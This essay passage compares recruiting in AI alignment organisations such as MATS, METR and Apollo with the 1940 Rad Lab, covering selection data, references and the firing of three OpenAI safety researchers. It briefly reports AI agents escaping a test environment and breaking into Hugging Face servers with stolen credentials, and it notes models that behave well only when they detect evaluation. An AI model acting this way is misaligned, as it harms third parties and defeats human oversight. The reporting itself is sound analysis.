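Some of the independent evaluators came from the same circle. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be, began in 2022 as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano had founded after leading alignment research at OpenAI. Beth Barnes, who ran the evaluation team and then METR when it became independent in late 2023, had also worked at OpenAI. Their experience there would have helped them decide what to test, but the group they founded would also evaluate their former employer's models.

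In late 2022, Christiano and Dario Amodei discussed what became the responsible scaling policy, which requires a company to take stronger precautions as its models become more capable. According to Anthropic, they wanted a third party to design it because other companies would be less likely to adopt a competitor's rules. Christiano designed it, and Anthropic announced its own version within a month or two of his. He was independent of Anthropic, but he was a former OpenAI colleague who had written a well-known 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei and Olah.

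The British government set up a taskforce on advanced AI in 2023 under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. It became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in 2025. Yarin Gal of Oxford was its first research director, and its early researchers included people from DeepMind and Redwood Research, a non-profit alignment group. Christiano and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio joined its advisory board.

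But the board also included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a senior doctor. A group of alignment researchers would probably not have found either among their friends. A government can recruit such people more easily than a start-up can. It also has less freedom to keep hiring through friends, because British civil service jobs normally require open competition on merit.

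### Apollo Research and the MATS fellowship

Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, in 2023. He had previously taken part in MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with established alignment researchers for about three months. In a testimonial published by MATS, he says Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". According to MATS, a tenth of the alumni who finished before 2025 have co-founded an active safety or security start-up, and more than 200 alumni work at places such as Anthropic, OpenAI, METR, Apollo and the UK institute. MATS also reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 now work in the field.

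A fellowship falls between asking friends and holding an open competition. Anyone can apply, and MATS welcomes technical researchers with no machine-learning experience, saying it wants talent that the usual routes overlook. A mentor can then watch a fellow work for three months before anyone offers a permanent job. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists the UK institute, Redwood and Anthropic's Alignment Science team among the groups that would host fellows, so all three could assess possible recruits.

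Most mentors are still people already known in the field. MATS says that in one round it used advisers' ratings to choose mentors and decide how many fellows each would get. It also accepted one late applicant who was very prominent in the field. Advisers therefore choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and some fellows found organisations and choose their own staff. The Rad Lab grew in a similar way, although Lawrence never invited applications from strangers.

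Getting into MATS has become much harder. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and about 4% in summer 2025. For summer 2026, about 120 of about 2,200 applicants (5.5%) received offers.

### How well can MATS pick researchers?

Unlike the Rad Lab, MATS has data on the people it turned down as well as those it accepted. MATS (2026) analyzes the program's own selection across five cohorts. In the latest cohort, a language model screened the applications and scored those that passed. The best 600 or so applicants then applied to particular mentors, who ranked the people they wanted.

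One of the tests, a standard coding exam, was not useful for predicting how well fellows would do. Their scores had almost no correlation with the ratings their mentors later gave them, even though an admitted applicant picked at random had outscored a random rejected one 70 to 78% of the time. Part of the reason may be that most fellows had scored well, leaving little variation to measure. The pattern appeared in three cohorts, though, and MATS's analyst recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight.

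Applications as a whole predicted mentors' ratings somewhat better, explaining 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in three cohorts. Most of what made a fellow successful therefore either didn't appear in the application or appeared in a form MATS hadn't learned to recognize. This supports Lawrence's instinct to rely on people who had watched a candidate work.

References from people in the field are the closest thing MATS has to Lawrence's method. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* sorted the summer 2026 applicants by where their referees worked. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* sorted 86 fellows from the previous cohort the same way and compared their ratings out of 10.

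| Referee's field | Ranked by a mentor, with such a referee | Ranked, without | Fellows with such a referee | Their average rating | Other fellows' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 19.6% | 7.2% | 32 | 7.65 | 7.31 |
| University AI research | 11.3% | 7.1% | 40 | 7.18 | 7.67 |
| AI industry | 10.2% | 8.3% | 21 | 7.19 | 7.52 |
| Other university science | 9.7% | 8.3% | 9 | 7.90 | 7.38 |

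Applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation were nearly three times as likely as others to make a mentor's list. Among those who became fellows, applicants with such a referee scored only a third of a point higher than the rest. MATS also had scores from a central review of applications for 59 of the fellows. Knowing whether a fellow had such a referee did not improve predictions based on those scores.

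These references may still be useful. Fellows admitted without one may have had stronger applications in other ways, which would make the two groups look alike afterwards. Pallais and Sands raised the same problem about studies of referred workers. Fellows whose referees worked in other sciences had the highest average in the table, but there were only nine such fellows.

Mentors' ratings are also an imperfect measure of research ability. Mentors scored fellows on four separate qualities, but a single overall impression accounted for 60 to 70% of the variation in scores. Mentors had often chosen the fellows they rated. They also gave the ratings at the end of the fellowship, too early to know whether the research would matter in five years.

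Mentors' ratings stayed about the same over four cohorts, even after MATS moved part of the review from individual mentors to a central process. MATS concluded that the applicant pool limits quality more than the scoring method does. If so, someone founding a team would gain more from reaching new candidates than from choosing more carefully among familiar ones.

Fellows value the contacts they make. When MATS surveyed 123 alumni in 2025 about how the programme had helped them, 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The most common answer, given by 32, was improved research or technical skill, although MATS emphasises connections and references over learning in its summary. Most respondents had stayed involved and done well, so the survey probably missed people whose new contacts didn't help them.

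### Why teams hire people they know

John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The resulting MATS report, *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, found that candidates were helped most by having worked directly with someone on the team or having the support of a colleague the team trusted. Either counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications.

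The interviewees attributed this to a shortage of senior researchers. Each can supervise only a few people well, so a bad hire takes up some of their limited attention as well as a salary. DuBridge's founding cohort had less of this problem because most of its members could build apparatus without supervision, and only Edward Bowen knew enough about radar to supervise them.

Managers especially want to know whether a candidate has "research taste", the ability to choose promising questions and drop unpromising ones without constant guidance. This is hard to test because months may pass before anyone knows whether a question was promising. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes a work test meant to measure it, which about 394 applicants took. Some of Teichman's interviewees thought even a three-month project was too short to tell an independent researcher from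 someone who does well under close supervision. Others wanted trials of only four weeks, so they could try four or five times as many people.

A reference helps only if the reader knows how generous the referee is. One complaint in the interviews was that "every professor says their students are brilliant". This is a good argument for relying on a small circle, since Rabi could interpret praise from Bainbridge better than praise from a stranger. MATS has suggested that mentors fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow's taste, speed, communication and independence, which outsiders could learn to interpret. Judging by the earlier ratings, mentors might give a fellow much the same score for all four qualities.

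Shared purpose is another reason to hire people you know. Daniela Amodei told the Stanford audience that co-founders should be able to draw what they want to build in separate rooms and come out with the same picture. Her brother told Bloomberg, more bluntly, that there was no point arguing with people at OpenAI whose vision he did not share and whom he did not trust, according to Business Today's *Why argue with someone when you don't have* (2026). A new company can hardly survive if its founders want different things. But if people who disagree always leave to form their own group, each group will have fewer people who might notice its mistakes.

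Hiring friends is also faster than taking open applications. The Rad Lab held its first group meeting 27 days after Lawrence called DuBridge. MATS opened applications for summer 2026 on 16 December and planned to announce its decisions between mid-March and early April, three months later at the earliest. People needed some of that time to apply, and automation wouldn't remove that part. But a language model can now read thousands of applications in far less time than the National Roster's staff took to punch their cards, so an open call need not take as long as it would have in 1940.

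### Who gets missed, and who checks the work

*Industrializing a small field*, an essay posted on LessWrong in August 2026, criticises AI alignment for waiting for people to apply. It argues that funders should approach senior researchers in neighbouring fields and offer them money to change direction. It gives the example of Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, cryptographers whose work on detecting cheating has become a model for verifying agreements about AI. The essay reports finding no public sign that an AI safety funder had ever asked them to do more of it.

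Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, makes a related case in *AI safety undervalues founders*. Kidd argues that bringing in more smart people need not lower the average quality of research, because most of them don't work on AI safety yet. Kidd adds that growth would probably be worthwhile even if quality fell, because programmes such as MATS can keep their standards high. Both arguments come from people inside the field, who have reason to want it to grow, but the gap they describe is real. A fellowship mostly attracts people who can take three months away from their current work, which rules out many established professors.

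Newcomers face strong competition. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* reports that acceptance rates below 5% are very common in AI safety. A low rate alone does not prove that outsiders are excluded. Only 11% of the summer 2026 applicants to MATS had a referee at an AI safety organisation, but they made up 26% of those whom mentors ranked. That is a large advantage, but about three-quarters of the ranked applicants had no such referee.

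Blind spots are harder to measure. In the founders' conversation, one of them called an apparent consensus in AI research "herding behavior masquerading as maturity and sophistication", referring to mainstream researchers who had dismissed both powerful AI and its dangers. A small group that prides itself on disagreeing with the mainstream can herd in the same way. One founder remembered a colleague at OpenAI saying, "I think I've created a good bubble here." The founders also believed that researchers had to build larger models to make them safe, and anyone who thought this reckless probably would not have joined them.

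The founders have been willing to admit mistakes. One said the 2016 safety paper had not picked the right problems, and that its real value was getting respected researchers at several institutions to take the subject seriously. But the founders reached that judgment years later, and an outside critic might have reached it sooner.

Independence matters most when one group has to check another's work. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* (MacKenzie) describes a letter from policy, safety and research leaders asking the government to investigate with the support of independent auditors. OpenAI brought in METR, which published a detailed report in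 late August. METR is legally independent of OpenAI, but the field is so small that evaluators may well have worked with the people they evaluate, or hope to work with them in the future.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whose careers show how closely connected the field is. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, they write that Korbak came from Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo. Before joining OpenAI, the three had started a paper with researchers across the industry on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

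OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required "a high degree of trust". It did not say publicly what each researcher had done. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also sent staff an internal memo.

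The researchers give a different account. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, said the company fired him over how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter says that OpenAI was still working out its rules during the investigation and that he tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni was negotiating with other companies over commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared. He wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

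Wang, whose case did not involve outside evaluators, had access to an executive's email for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to do so. She then accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about new model designs to a news site.

The researchers' account is much more detailed than OpenAI's, so it is easier to check, but it could still be false. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing the information it was trying to protect. Nobody outside the company can yet say whether the three broke a clear rule or one that had changed.

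Both sides appeal to trust. OpenAI needs to trust its staff with secrets, while the researchers want safety staff and outside experts to trust one another enough to talk freely, and fear that colleagues will now avoid such conversations. People with friends at METR, Apollo and the UK institute are useful to a company partly because they can call those friends, but the same friendships make it harder for the company to control what they say.

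The Rad Lab and Bell Laboratories faced a milder version of this problem when they banned informal calls between their scientists. But they were building the same radar sets, while METR was investigating OpenAI. METR could have lacked the facts without enough contact with OpenAI, but too much contact could have made its report less independent. The letter asks OpenAI to state how its staff may work with outside safety groups and to keep its promise to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Clear rules would have helped whichever account is correct.

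### How alignment hiring differs from 1940

Nobody in AI alignment seems to have published a comparison with the Rad Lab's recruiting. Writers usually draw comparisons with the Manhattan Project instead. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, for example, uses the name for a joint project with rules on the kinds of AI research that companies may do on their own. *Industrializing a small field* comes closest, because it praises Vannevar Bush for personally recruiting Compton, Conant, Jewett and the physicist Richard Tolman, who then mobilised others. But its main example is the atomic bomb, and it does not discuss how Lawrence and DuBridge chose their staff.

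The two groups of recruiters drew on different labour markets. Lawrence took people from nuclear physics and put them to work on radar. His first thirty recruits were equivalent to roughly 2% of the American physics doctorates of the 1930s, and the armed forces had no other use for most of them yet. Thirty people would be 5% of the technical researchers in AI safety in 2025, and they would already have been working on the problem. When OpenAI hired Wang from the UK institute and Balesni from Apollo, two of the organisations that check companies like OpenAI each lost an experienced person.

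An alignment team that truly followed Lawrence's method would hire capable people from outside alignment, as he hired people from outside radar. Anthropic's founders did some of this by recruiting physicists such as Kaplan. It is harder now because AI companies compete for the same mathematicians, physicists and engineers, whereas Lawrence had few rivals in October 1940.

The Rad Lab also had a much clearer test of success. When its staff tracked a small plane in February 1941, they showed that the radar could detect aircraft, and the plane's echo did not depend on whether the radar was being tested. A reassuring result from an alignment test is harder to interpret, because a model that recognises the test may behave well only until it ends. Balesni was among the first to notice that models could tell when someone was evaluating them. Reading a model's written reasoning can help, but Korbak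 and his co-authors warn that this is becoming less reliable.

This makes it harder to correct a bad choice of staff. If Lawrence's friends had been bad at radar, it would have been obvious within months. An alignment team could work for years on a method that fails only with more capable models, while colleagues who share its assumptions continue to praise the work. People are most tempted to rely on a trusted friend's opinion when they have no better measure, which is also when they can't easily tell whether the friend is right.

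The personal stakes also differ. The Rad Lab's founders took leave from their universities, drew pay based on their old salaries and mostly expected to return. Alignment research is a career, and some employers can make their staff rich. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes that a stock market listing could let some Anthropic employees sell shares they have earned. A MATS fellow, by contrast, gets a stipend of $19,200, and non-profits and governments cannot offer shares. Equity gives researchers a financial interest in the company whose models they are supposed to judge. Researchers without equity may also hesitate to criticise a group they might want to join later, because so few other groups do this work.

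The Rad Lab's sections were all making parts of the same device, whereas alignment researchers disagree about what to build. MATS found that mentors in interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, particularly valued mathematics and research skills, while those working on ways to control and oversee models cared more about software engineering and soft skills. The two groups could reasonably choose different people from the same applicants.

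Hiring preferences may also change quickly. Most of the technical organisations in Teichman's interviews wanted people who could run experiments within an existing research programme. But they expected AI to take over much of that work, and a majority thought that within two years they would place more value on people who could start new programmes. A founder who asks close colleagues for names today will probably hear about people who are good at the colleagues' own kind of research.
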